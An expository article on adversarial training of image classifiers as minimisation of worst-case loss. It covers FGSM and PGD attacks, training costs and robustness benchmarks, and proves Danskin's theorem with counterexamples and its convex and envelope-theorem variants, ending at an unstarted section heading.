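# Adversarial training as stochastic gradient descent on the worst-case loss, and the role of Danskin's theorem

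## What loss does adversarial training minimise?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to avoid mistakes when its inputs are changed in small, deliberately chosen ways. For each input, an algorithm searches for the allowed change that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to do better on the changed inputs. Early work on the method focused on image classifiers, and most of the theory concerns them.

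A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a probability for each of a fixed number of classes. Training adjusts the classifier's weights, which are numbers written together as θ. A loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier with weights θ does on x when the correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

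Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss E[L(θ, x, y)] small, where E stands for the average over the data. The standard tool is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It draws a small random batch of examples and moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss on them:

θ ← θ − η · (average of ∇θL(θ, x, y) over the batch)

Here η is the step size and ∇θL is the gradient, the vector of partial derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. It points in the direction of steepest increase. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a random batch gives the right direction on average. Computing the gradient takes one forward pass through the network to find the loss and one backward pass to find the derivatives. The same backward pass can also compute ∇xL, the gradient with respect to the input, which most attacks use.

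A network with a low average loss can still misclassify inputs very close to the data. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change that would make a network choose another label. They found one for every image they tried, usually too faint to notice, and called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise was much less effective. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. In the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) argue that this is unsurprising, since the average loss doesn't account for an attacker. Inputs that almost never occur naturally have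 almost no effect on an average.

### From the average loss to the robust loss

The remedy is to change the loss that training minimises. This first requires choosing a perturbation set S, which contains every change δ that the attacker may add to an input. S is usually a norm ball, which contains all δ of size at most ε. The ℓ∞ norm measures size by the largest absolute entry of δ, so the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm measures size by Euclidean length, so ε limits the combined change across all pixels.

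Now fix one example (x, y) and write g(θ, δ) = L(θ, x + δ, y) for its loss after the perturbation δ. Ordinary training deals only with g(θ, 0). The robust loss of the example is the worst value over the whole set,

φ(θ) = sup { g(θ, δ) : δ ∈ S }

and the average over examples is the quantity that adversarial training aims to lower:

ρ(θ) = E[φ(θ)] = E[ sup { L(θ, x + δ, y) : δ ∈ S } ]

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote the problem in this form, with "max" in place of "sup", in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They split it into an inner maximisation, which searches for the worst δ at fixed weights, and an outer minimisation, which adjusts the weights to lower the resulting loss.

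If φ is below log 2, about 0.69, the cross-entropy is below log 2 for every δ in S. The correct label then keeps more than half the probability throughout S, so no allowed perturbation can change the classifier's answer. A small average loss over random perturbations gives no such guarantee. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on digits with random noise of up to ε on each pixel. Against deliberate perturbations of the same size, these networks still made errors on 86% to 90% of images, about as many as a network with no special training. Training on deliberate perturbations reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

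In one simple case φ has a formula. Logistic regression separates two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, by the sign of a score w·x + b, with loss log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). A perturbation adds w·δ to the score. If every entry of δ must lie between −ε and ε, the attacker does most damage by pushing each pixel the full distance against the correct label, δⱼ = −ε y sign(wⱼ), which costs the classifier ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. Hence

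φ(w, b) = log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

The term ε‖w‖₁ grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves further than before. With 784 pixels, a typical weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the score shifts by 9.8. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic model told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, but perturbations with ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, raised its error to 99%. The formula resembles a familiar penalty on large weights, but they point out that this penalty is inside the loss, so it fades once the classifier is right by a wide margin.

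### Supremum and maximum

The definition of φ uses a supremum, the smallest number that no value of the loss exceeds. The supremum is a maximum if some perturbation reaches it. The difference matters because a training algorithm needs a perturbation to train on, not just the value of the supremum.

In the logistic regression example, if each pixel had to move by strictly less than ε, the attacker could get arbitrarily close to the loss in the formula above but never reach it. For every perturbation there would be a slightly worse one, so no worst perturbation would exist. Allowing a move of exactly ε ensures that one does.

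A continuous function on a closed, bounded set in finitely many dimensions attains its supremum. Some sequence of perturbations in S has losses that approach the supremum. Because S is bounded, a subsequence converges. Its limit lies in S because S is closed, and the loss at the limit equals the supremum because the loss is continuous. A norm ball that includes its boundary is closed and bounded, and so is the part of it that keeps pixel values within their legal range. The usual layers of an image network are continuous, including ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. For such networks, "sup" and "max" therefore give the same number, and at least one perturbation in S maximises the loss.

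Many perturbations may maximise the loss. If some weight wⱼ in the logistic model is zero, the attacker can set the perturbation of pixel j to anything in its range without changing the loss.

### One perturbation for each example

SGD works on batches, which makes sense only if the loss is an average of separate terms, one per example. The robust loss has this structure because the attacker may choose a different δ for every image. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, and Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, both wrote the training problem in this way, as a sum of maxima. They could equally have written it as one maximum of the summed loss over all the perturbations together:

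max { g₁(θ, δ₁) + … + gₙ(θ, δₙ) : every δᵢ ∈ S } = max g₁(θ, ·) + … + max gₙ(θ, ·)

The left side cannot exceed the right, since no term can exceed its own maximum, and the two are equal because the attacker can set every δᵢ to its own maximiser at the same time. (For an average over a continuous distribution, one must also choose the maximisers measurably, which is possible when the loss is continuous and S is closed and bounded.) An algorithm can therefore attack each image in a batch separately, without using the rest of the data.

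The equality fails when all examples share a single perturbation, known as a universal perturbation. Let S be the interval from −1 to 1 and take two examples with losses 1 + δ and 1 − δ. With separate perturbations, the attacker can raise each loss to 2, for an average of 2. With a shared perturbation, the losses always add up to 2, for an average of 1. An algorithm that attacked one example at a time would compute an average of 2 in both cases, which is wrong for the shared problem. Larger batches reduce this error only gradually. The expected worst case over a random batch is never smaller than the worst case over the full data, and it is usually larger. Ordinary minibatch SGD suits ρ because ρ allows a separate perturbation for each image.

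### The attacks and the training loop

For a deep network no formula gives the maximiser, so practitioners search for it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, replaces the loss near x by its linear approximation L(θ, x, y) + ∇xL·δ. Over the ℓ∞ ball each pixel contributes its own term to the product, and the largest contribution comes from moving the full distance ε in the direction of that pixel's derivative:

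δ = ε · sign(∇xL(θ, x, y))

For logistic regression this is the exact maximiser. Shaham and colleagues show that the same reasoning gives different steps for other norms. The ℓ2 ball gives a step along the gradient itself, and the ℓ1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, gives a step that changes only one or a few pixels.

A linear approximation can be poor at distance ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

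δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇xL(θ, x + δ, y)) )

The projection Π maps a point to the nearest point of S. For the ℓ∞ ball, it clips each entry to [−ε, ε]. The search usually starts at a random point of S. The name "projected gradient descent" confuses newcomers because the attack performs gradient ascent on the loss, which is equivalent to descent on the negative loss.

With an attack in hand, adversarial training runs as follows.

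1. Draw a random batch of examples (x, y).
2. For each example, pick a random starting perturbation δ in S.
3. Apply the PGD step K times with the weights θ fixed.
4. Hold the resulting δ fixed and compute ∇θL(θ, x + δ, y) for each example.
5. Average these gradients over the batch, move θ a step of size η against the average, and return to the first step.

Adversarial training is slower than ordinary training because of the attack. Each of the K PGD steps needs one forward and one backward run through the network, and the weight update needs another, so each batch takes about K + 1 runs in each direction instead of one. With a single attack step, the training time doubles. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, reported that training with seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, took 5,418 minutes, against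 780 minutes for ordinary training of a similar network. This is 6.9 times as long, slightly below the factor of 8 expected from counting runs and close to the rougher estimate of K, here 7, in *Fast is better than free* (2020).

To reduce the computation, Shafahi and colleagues proposed an algorithm that keeps the same batch for several updates in a row and uses each backward pass twice, once to change the weights and once to change δ. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes and the network classified 46.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.8% for the slower method. Because the weights change with every update to δ, the algorithm never solves the inner maximisation at any fixed θ.

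### Where the formula came from

Mądry and colleagues trace their formula to the statistician Abraham Wald. In work published from 1939 onwards, Wald judged a decision rule by its largest risk over the possible states of the world and looked for the rule that makes this risk smallest. Wald's worst case is a single state of the world for the whole problem, whereas ρ takes the worst case separately for each example and then averages the resulting losses.

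Robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics, brought the idea closer to its present form. In this field, the data of a problem may lie anywhere in a given "uncertainty set", and the goal is to find the solution with the smallest worst-case loss. Shaham and colleagues recall an example in which one chooses x to make ‖Ax − b‖₂ small, but an adversary may add to the matrix A any error whose entries have a root sum of squares of at most γ. The worst such error lengthens the residual by exactly γ‖x‖₂, so the robust problem is the same as minimising ‖Ax − b‖₂ + γ‖x‖₂. Protecting against bad data therefore adds a penalty on large solutions, much as it did for logistic regression.

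Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as "minimizing the worst case error", but the loss they used for deep networks was the average of the ordinary loss and the loss at the FGSM perturbation. The two papers of 2015 wrote down the sum of maxima explicitly and trained only on perturbed inputs, but still computed the perturbations from a linear approximation. Mądry and colleagues kept the objective and replaced the one-step attack with PGD from random starting points. They argued from experiments that PGD finds maxima good enough for training.

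### How robust the resulting networks are

Their result on CIFAR-10 became the reference point for later work. They trained a wide residual network against seven-step PGD, which could change each pixel by up to 8 on its scale of 0 to 255 (usually written ε = 8/255). The network correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% of those perturbed by a 20-step PGD attack. The same design without adversarial training reached 95.2% on clean images. In tests by Shafahi and colleagues, a normally trained network scored 0.00% under the 20-step attack.

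Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack. Mądry's network scored 56.1% against FGSM and 50.0% against seven steps of PGD. Each figure is an upper bound on the share of images the network classifies correctly under every perturbation in S, since a stronger search might find perturbations that a weaker one missed. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore tests all its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. Mądry's method scores 44.04% on this test. The algorithm of Shafahi and colleagues, which needs less computation and had scored a point higher than Mądry's under PGD, scores 41.47%.

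The leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255 dates from 2024 and was trained using 300 million synthetic images. It has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first, but the leaderboard may be out of date, since *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models in this category and none published after 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, presented by Wu, Song and colleagues in 2025, reports higher accuracy, with 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images.

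That is a gain of about 31 percentage points over Mądry's method under the same type of test, and much of it seems to come from data and computing power. In a shorter experiment with a smaller network, Wu and colleagues measured 56.9% accuracy against 40-step PGD when they trained on the original CIFAR-10 images alone, and 73.8% when nine tenths of the images came from a generative model. Their objective also differs somewhat from ρ, because it adds to the ordinary loss a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's predictions. Changes of 8 parts in 255 still cause errors on a quarter of the test images.

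### The gradient of a maximum

The loop above treats ρ as if it were an ordinary loss, even though the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Let δ*(θ) be a maximiser at weights θ, so that φ(θ) = g(θ, δ*(θ)). Then θ affects φ directly, through the network, and indirectly, through δ*(θ). Step 4 differentiates only through the direct route. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed this omission in their own method. FGSM uses the sign function, whose derivative is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent cannot account for how the attack will respond to new weights. They tried smoother attacks that allow the full derivative, but these improved the network less.

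It is also unclear whether φ has a gradient. As the weights change, the worst perturbation can jump from one part of S to another, and the graph of φ may have a corner where it jumps. Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, a lecture for students of optimisation, asks at this point how one can differentiate a maximum. Huang and colleagues had offered a preliminary answer in 2015, a proposition that the shortcut in step 4 gives the correct derivative for almost all weights. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that it is not clear in advance whether a step against this gradient lowers ρ, and they appealed to Danskin's theorem, a 1960s result on the derivatives of maxima, to justify the step.

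## What does Danskin's theorem say, and why is it true?

The theorem comes from military planning. In about 1951, the mathematician John Danskin encountered the problem of protecting cities from missiles at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. A defender divides anti-missile defences among the cities. An attacker sees the division and then aims missiles to destroy as much as possible. If F(x, y) is the value that survives when the defender chooses x and the attacker chooses y, the defender wants the x that maximizes the minimum of F(x, y) over y. Danskin (1967) treated this and similar problems in *The Theory of Max-Min and its Application to Weapons Allocation Problems*, including the choice between Minuteman and Polaris missiles, systems too large to hide from an opponent.

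In all these problems, one side moves first and the other replies with full knowledge of the move. Danskin's 1966 paper gives the example of defences that must be built "in concrete" long before the battle. To improve such a defence, a planner has to know how the minimum changes with x when the attacker's best reply also changes with x. Danskin found that this required a new kind of derivative. A 1967 US Navy report, *Optimum System Choice for Strategic Retaliation*, applied the theory to comparing missile systems by their cost and how well they would survive a first strike.

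Adversarial training has the same order of moves. The defender sets the weights θ first, and the attacker picks δ knowing them. The defender minimises a maximum instead of maximising a minimum, but one theorem covers both cases because the minimum of F is the negative of the maximum of −F.

### The statement

The new derivative is the directional derivative. It measures how fast φ changes as the weights leave θ in a direction h:

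φ'(θ, h) = limit of [φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)] / t as t shrinks to 0 through positive values

Because t stays positive, the derivative is one-sided. For example, |θ| has no ordinary derivative at zero, but its directional derivative there is 1 both to the right (h = 1) and to the left (h = −1), because it rises at the same rate either way. Where φ has a gradient, φ'(θ, h) is h·∇φ(θ).

Danskin's theorem has three conditions.

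1. The perturbation set S is compact and does not depend on θ. For perturbations with finitely many entries, compact means closed and bounded.
2. The loss g(θ, δ) is continuous.
3. The gradient ∇θg(θ, δ) exists everywhere and is jointly continuous: it changes only a little when θ and δ both change a little at the same time.

Write M(θ) for the set of maximisers at the weights θ. Under these conditions φ has a directional derivative in every direction, and

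φ'(θ, h) = max { h·∇θg(θ, δ) : δ ∈ M(θ) }

If there is only one maximiser δ*, then φ has a gradient at θ, and it is the gradient at the maximiser:

∇φ(θ) = ∇θg(θ, δ*)

Adversarial training relies on this second formula. We can compute the left side by finding δ*, holding it fixed, and running an ordinary backward pass.

The theorem does not require the loss to be convex in θ, or to be concave or even differentiable in δ, and S can have any shape, including a finite set of points. For example, let S contain only −1 and 1, and let g(θ, δ) = θδ, so that φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 both perturbations are maximisers, and the formula gives φ'(0, h) = max(h, −h) = |h|, which is the correct directional derivative of |θ| at 0.

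The version that Mądry and colleagues state in their appendix leaves out the second condition, and without it a maximiser may not exist. For example, let S be the closed interval from 0 to 1, and let the loss be δ for δ < 1 and 0 at δ = 1, whatever the weights. The gradient with respect to θ is zero everywhere and therefore continuous, but no perturbation reaches the supremum of 1. The omission doesn't matter for image classifiers, whose loss is continuous in the input. Slightly less than continuity in δ is also enough. Yu (2012), in *The Differentiability of the Upper Envelop*, proves a version in which the loss at a perturbation may be higher than its limit from nearby perturbations, but not lower.

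### The proof

If θ is a single number, each δ in S gives a curve, the graph of g(θ, δ) against θ. The graph of φ is the top edge of all these curves. At any given θ, it touches the curve of the maximising δ, and everywhere else it lies on or above that curve. So φ cannot rise more slowly than the curve it touches. The harder part is showing that φ cannot rise faster by switching to other curves.

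**Lower bound.** Take any maximiser δ at θ, so that φ(θ) = g(θ, δ). After a step to θ + th, the same δ is still in S, so φ(θ + th) is at least g(θ + th, δ). Subtracting and dividing by t gives

[φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)] / t ≥ [g(θ + th, δ) − g(θ, δ)] / t

As t shrinks, the right side approaches h·∇θg(θ, δ). This holds for every maximiser δ, so every limit of the left side is at least the largest of these values.

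For the **upper bound**, we choose step lengths t₁, t₂, … that shrink to zero and along which the left side above approaches its largest possible limit. For each tₙ, we let δₙ be a maximiser at the new weights θ + tₙh. Because S is compact, some subsequence of these perturbations converges to a point δ̄ in S, and we keep only that subsequence.

The limit δ̄ is a maximiser at the original weights θ. Since δₙ is the worst perturbation at θ + tₙh, we have g(θ + tₙh, δₙ) ≥ g(θ + tₙh, δ) for every δ in S. Because g is continuous, taking n → ∞ gives g(θ, δ̄) ≥ g(θ, δ).

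Now compare the losses. Each δₙ is in S, so φ(θ) is at least g(θ, δₙ), and therefore

[φ(θ + tₙh) − φ(θ)] / tₙ ≤ [g(θ + tₙh, δₙ) − g(θ, δₙ)] / tₙ = h·∇θg(θ + sₙh, δₙ)

for some sₙ between 0 and tₙ. The equality is the mean value theorem, by which a differentiable function has, somewhere on an interval, a slope equal to its average slope over that interval. As n grows, θ + sₙh approaches θ and δₙ approaches δ̄, so by joint continuity the right side approaches h·∇θg(θ, δ̄). Since δ̄ is a maximiser at θ, this is no larger than the maximum in the theorem. The two bounds agree, which proves the formula.

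**The gradient.** When δ* is the only maximiser, the formula reads φ'(θ, h) = h·∇θg(θ, δ*), which is linear in h, as it should be for a function with a gradient. Linearity is not quite sufficient, because the approximation could get worse and worse as the direction varies. What rules this out is that φ is locally Lipschitz: near θ, its value changes by at most a constant C times the distance moved. To see why, note that two maxima over the same set cannot differ by more than the largest difference between the functions,

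|φ(θ′) − φ(θ″)| ≤ max { |g(θ′, δ) − g(θ″, δ)| : δ ∈ S } ≤ C‖θ′ − θ″‖

where C is the greatest length of ∇θg over a small ball of weights and all of S. It is finite because S is compact and the gradient is continuous. With finitely many weights, a locally Lipschitz function whose directional derivatives are linear in h has a gradient.

A unique maximiser is sufficient for this but not necessary. If a program crops the border of an image before classifying it, the attacker can change the border in any way without affecting the loss or its gradient, so the maximiser is not unique, but φ may still be smooth. φ has a gradient at θ exactly when all the maximisers there give the same gradient of g. Suppose φ has a gradient. Then reversing h must reverse the sign of φ'(θ, h), so the largest value of h·∇θg among the maximisers equals the smallest. This can hold for every h only if the gradients are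 all equal.

For a training set of n examples, ρ is the average of n functions φ, so its directional derivative is the average of theirs. If each example has a single maximiser, ∇ρ is the average of the gradients at those maximisers, and SGD can estimate it from random batches.

### Why the maximiser's movement drops out

The proof never asks how the maximiser moves as the weights change. It is still useful to see where that movement goes in the chain rule. Suppose, for the moment, that θ and δ are single numbers and that the maximiser δ*(θ) is unique and differentiable. Then φ(θ) = g(θ, δ*(θ)), and

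dφ/dθ = ∂g/∂θ + (∂g/∂δ) · (dδ*/dθ)

The last product is the indirect effect that the training loop leaves out. If δ* lies in the interior of S, the loss has a peak there, so ∂g/∂δ = 0 and the product is zero.

Attacks usually end on the boundary of S, though, where the loss may still be rising as δ leaves the set, so ∂g/∂δ need not be zero and the argument needs a small change. With θ fixed, let g(θ, δ*(θ′)) be the loss at θ under the perturbation that is worst for other weights θ′. Every such perturbation lies in S, so none of them can produce a higher loss at θ than δ*(θ) does. As a function of θ′, this loss is therefore greatest at θ′ = θ, so its derivative there, which is the indirect term, is zero.

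A quadratic example, adapted from one for a minimum in Blondel and Roulet's *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), illustrates the theorem. Let g(θ, δ) = δ − θδ²/2, with S the interval from 0 to 2. For θ above 1/2, the maximiser is δ* = 1/θ and the maximum is φ(θ) = 1/(2θ). At θ = 1, the maximiser is 1 and φ is 0.5. Holding δ at 1, the derivative of g with respect to θ is −δ²/2 = −0.5, which equals the derivative of φ at θ = 1.

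If θ increases to 1.1 and the attacker keeps δ = 1, the loss falls to 0.45. If the attacker switches to the new best choice, δ = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91, the loss is 0.4545, about 0.0045 higher. If θ increases only to 1.01, the two losses are 0.49500 and 0.49505, a difference of 0.00005. A step one tenth as long makes the benefit of adjusting roughly a hundred times smaller. A derivative is the limit of change divided by step length, so a benefit that shrinks with the square of the step contributes nothing to it, although the benefit is not zero for a step of ordinary size.

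The online tutorial *Mathematical methods for economic theory* points out that the chain-rule derivation assumes a unique solution that is differentiable in the parameter, but that the conclusion requires neither assumption. These assumptions can fail for neural networks, where the worst perturbation can change abruptly as the parameters change.

### A linear classifier worked by hand

For logistic regression, we can compute the gradient of φ in two ways and compare the results. In this example, the weights are w = (1, −2) with no constant term b, the input is x = (0.5, −1) with label y = 1, and an attacker may change each entry of x by at most ε = 0.1.

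The margin y(w·x) is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so the classifier is correct, and its loss is log(1 + e^(−2.5)) ≈ 0.079. The loss is largest when each entry moves the full 0.1 against the sign of its weight, so the maximiser is δ* = (−0.1, 0.1) and the worst input is (0.4, −0.9). The margin there is 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.2, and the robust loss is log(1 + e^(−2.2)) ≈ 0.105.

By Danskin's theorem, we may fix the input at (0.4, −0.9) and differentiate the ordinary logistic loss with respect to w. For y = 1 and an input z, that gradient is −p·z, where p = 1/(1 + e^(w·z)) is the probability given to the wrong label. Here p = 1/(1 + e^2.2) ≈ 0.0998, so the gradient is

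−0.0998 × (0.4, −0.9) ≈ (−0.040, 0.090)

The other way is to use the closed formula for the robust loss, φ(w) = log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x)), which no longer contains δ. The derivative of ‖w‖₁ is the vector of signs of the weights, (1, −1), so

∇φ(w) = 0.0998 × [0.1 × (1, −1) − (0.5, −1)] = 0.0998 × (−0.4, 0.9) ≈ (−0.040, 0.090)

The two agree. A step of size 1 against this gradient changes the weights to about (1.040, −2.090) and lowers the robust loss by 0.0092, from 0.1051 to 0.0958. The estimate from the gradient alone is a fall of 0.0097. The maximiser doesn't move in this example because it depends only on the signs of the weights, which the step doesn't change.

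The signs do matter if a weight is zero. With weights w = (0, −2), any δ₁ from −0.1 to 0.1, together with δ₂ = 0.1, maximises the loss. The margin is 1.8 in every case, and p ≈ 0.142. But the gradient with respect to the first weight is −0.142 × (0.5 + δ₁), which varies with the choice of maximiser, from −0.057 at δ₁ = −0.1 to −0.085 at δ₁ = 0.1.

Danskin's formula gives the correct value for each direction. If the first weight increases from zero, h = (1, 0), and the largest value of h·∇g is −0.057. If it decreases, h = (−1, 0), and the largest value is 0.085. So the slope of φ is −0.085 just to the left of zero and −0.057 just to the right, and the graph has a kink at zero, as does the term ε|w₁| in the closed formula. The kink arises because the attacker wants a low first entry when the weight is positive and a high one when it is negative. φ has no gradient at the kink, but that alone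 doesn't determine whether a step against one of the available gradients lowers φ.

### What happens when a condition fails

Each condition does a particular job in the proof, and simple examples in one dimension show what happens without it.

*S is not closed.* Let S = [0, 1) and g(θ, δ) = θδ. For θ > 0 the supremum is θ, so φ has slope 1, but there is no maximiser, so the formula can't be applied. A perturbation of 0.999 would still give nearly the right slope. If we change the loss to g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ(1 − δ), however, the formula gives the wrong slope. At θ = 0 the loss is −δ(1 − δ), which is zero at δ = 0 and negative elsewhere on S, so δ = 0 is the only maximiser. The derivative of g with respect to θ is δ, so the theorem would give a slope of 0. But for small positive θ, perturbations near 1 yield losses as close to θ as we like, while δ = 0 yields 0. So φ(θ) = θ, and the true slope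 to the right of θ = 0 is 1.

The proof's upper bound fails here because the near-maximisers δₙ converge to 1, which is outside S. The lower bound still holds, since 1 is at least 0. Adding the point 1 to S repairs the formula, because θ = 0 then has two maximisers, 0 and 1, and the larger of their derivatives is 1.

Another option is to keep S as it is and change the formula. Yu replaces maximisers with maximising sequences of perturbations, whose losses approach the supremum, and takes the largest limit of the derivatives along them. Instead of compactness, this requires the loss to approach its linear approximation in θ at the same rate for all δ. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version with approximate maximisers for a different reason. The usual proof extracts a convergent subsequence without giving a way to compute it, which a constructive proof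 can't do.

The theorem can fail when S depends on the weights. Let S(θ) be the interval from 0 to θ, for θ > 0, and let the loss be g(θ, δ) = δ. The attacker chooses δ = θ, so φ(θ) = θ and its slope is 1. But g doesn't contain θ, so ∂g/∂θ = 0 and the theorem would give a slope of 0. The change in φ comes entirely from the maximiser moving, which has a negligible effect when S is fixed. Both bounds in the proof use the same perturbation at two different weights. When θ increases, the new maximiser is outside the old S, so the upper bound fails. When θ decreases, the old maximiser is outside the new S, so the lower bound fails.

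A norm ball with a fixed ε avoids this problem. The problem arises if the attacker can instead make any change to the image that moves the network's own internal features by at most some amount, because training changes the features and S changes with them. Sometimes a change of variables helps. In the example, substituting δ = θu, with u between 0 and 1, makes the allowed set fixed. The loss becomes θu, and its derivative at the maximiser u = 1 is 1, the correct value. When S(θ) is defined by inequalities, Yu gives a formula that adds a term for each constraint, under assumptions that include concavity in δ. Each term is the rate at which the constraint relaxes as θ changes, multiplied by the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is the extra loss the attacker gains per unit of relaxation. Both factors are 1 in the example.

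*The gradient is not jointly continuous.* Let S be the interval from 0 to 1, endpoints included, and let

g(θ, δ) = 2θ²δ / (θ² + δ²)

with g(0, 0) = 0. This loss is continuous, and for every fixed δ it is a smooth function of θ. At θ = 0 the loss is zero for every δ, so every δ is a maximiser, and the derivative with respect to θ is zero for all of them. The formula gives a slope of 0. But for small θ the attacker can choose δ = |θ|, for a loss of exactly |θ|, and no other choice does better. So φ(θ) = |θ| near zero, and its slope to the right is 1. The derivative of g at the moving maximiser δ = θ is 1 however small θ is, and then drops to 0 at the limit. It is therefore not enough for the loss to be smooth in the weights for each perturbation separately. For a network built from smooth units and a smooth loss, joint continuity holds automatically, because the gradient is itself a composition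 of continuous functions of θ and δ. Units with kinks, such as ReLU, need separate treatment.

### The convex version

When g is convex in θ for every δ, more is true. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so φ is too, and one can describe its kinks with subgradients. A subgradient of a convex function φ at θ is a vector v with

φ(θ′) ≥ φ(θ) + v·(θ′ − θ) for every θ′

A subgradient at θ is the slope of a plane that touches the graph at θ and never rises above it. At a smooth point, the gradient is the only subgradient. There are many at a kink, such as the one in the absolute value function at zero, where every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient.

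In a doctoral thesis on control, Bertsekas (1971), in *Control of uncertain systems with a set-membership description of the uncertainty*, extended Danskin's theorem to convex functions, including functions that are not differentiable. In the differentiable case, the set of subgradients of φ at θ is

∂φ(θ) = convex hull of { ∇θg(θ, δ) : δ ∈ M(θ) }

The convex hull of a set of vectors contains all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For the logistic classifier with w = (0, −2), the hull is the line segment from (−0.057, 0.128) to (−0.085, 0.128).

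Half of this formula takes one line to prove. If δ is a maximiser at θ, then for any other weights θ′

φ(θ′) ≥ g(θ′, δ) ≥ g(θ, δ) + ∇θg(θ, δ)·(θ′ − θ) = φ(θ) + ∇θg(θ, δ)·(θ′ − θ)

where the middle inequality is convexity. So the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of φ, and a training algorithm can use whichever maximiser its attack happens to find. Subgradients have a well-developed theory for convex functions, with methods that provably approach the minimum. The other half of the formula, that there are no further subgradients, agrees with Danskin's result: the directional derivative of a convex function is the largest value of h·v over its subgradients v, and averaging vectors cannot produce a larger value than the best of them.

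Machine-learning papers often cite a convex version under Danskin's name. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) does so in its analysis of robust training on data from Gaussian distributions. The negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian is not convex in its mean and covariance, so the paper first rewrites the problem in other parameters to make it convex. Blondel and Roulet trace the confusion over names to Bertsekas, who used "Danskin's theorem" for a result with different assumptions. The convex version does not cover deep networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights. The subgradient inequality above can then fail, and only the directional formula still holds.

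### The envelope theorem

Economists call this idea the envelope theorem, because φ is the upper envelope of a family of curves. In a typical application, g is a firm's profit, θ is the price of its product, and δ is the quantity it makes. If a bakery sells 1,000 loaves a day and the price rises by a penny, its daily profit rises by about 1,000 pence. The bakery may also respond by baking a few more loaves, but these add almost nothing to its profit, because at the old price the last loaf brought in only about what it cost to make.

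Textbook versions of the theorem required a convex set of choices and other structure. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, removed these requirements. They proved that the formula holds wherever the maximum is differentiable in the parameter, for any set of choices at all. The proof is short. Let δ* be a maximiser at θ, and consider the difference

φ(θ′) − g(θ′, δ*)

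as θ′ varies. It is never negative, because φ is the supremum, and it is zero at θ′ = θ. So it has a minimum there. If φ and g both have gradients at θ, the gradient of the difference must be zero, which means ∇φ(θ) = ∇θg(θ, δ*). Compactness and continuity in δ play no part.

This more general result requires knowing beforehand that φ has a gradient at θ, whereas Danskin's conditions give a one-sided derivative without assuming anything about φ. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) draws the same contrast. The paper is about generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce realistic data while another, the adversary, learns to tell its output from real data. Milgrom and Segal wrote their proof for a parameter between 0 and 1, and the paper extends it to a vector of weights, explicitly assuming that the gradients exist.

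Under Danskin's conditions φ is locally Lipschitz, so by Rademacher's theorem it has a gradient everywhere except on a set of weights of volume zero. At all other weights, Milgrom and Segal's argument applies to every maximiser, so it doesn't matter which one the attack finds. This is essentially Huang and colleagues' 2015 proposition.

Milgrom and Segal also have a version for changes of any size, which Yu restates for general directions. Move the weights along a straight line from θ to θ + h, and at each point θ + sh choose any maximiser δₛ. Under Danskin's conditions,

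φ(θ + h) − φ(θ) = ∫ h·∇θg(θ + sh, δₛ) ds, with s running from 0 to 1

The gradient chosen at a kink does not affect the integral. For φ(θ) = |θ|, going from −1 to 1, the derivative at the maximiser is −1 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second. The integral is therefore zero, whatever value is used at θ = 0, which matches |1| − |−1| = 0. However often the maximiser jumps, integrating the gradient at the maximiser along the path gives the exact change in the robust loss.

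A later economics paper, *The Converse Envelope Theorem* (Sinander, 2022), proves that the envelope formula holds exactly when the choices satisfy a first-order condition, again with no structure on the choice set. So if a choice rule satisfies the formula, small adjustments cannot improve it to first order, though it may not be a true maximiser. The paper uses this result to study how a seller can design a market for information.

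## Is the gradient at a worst-case perturbation always a descent direction?

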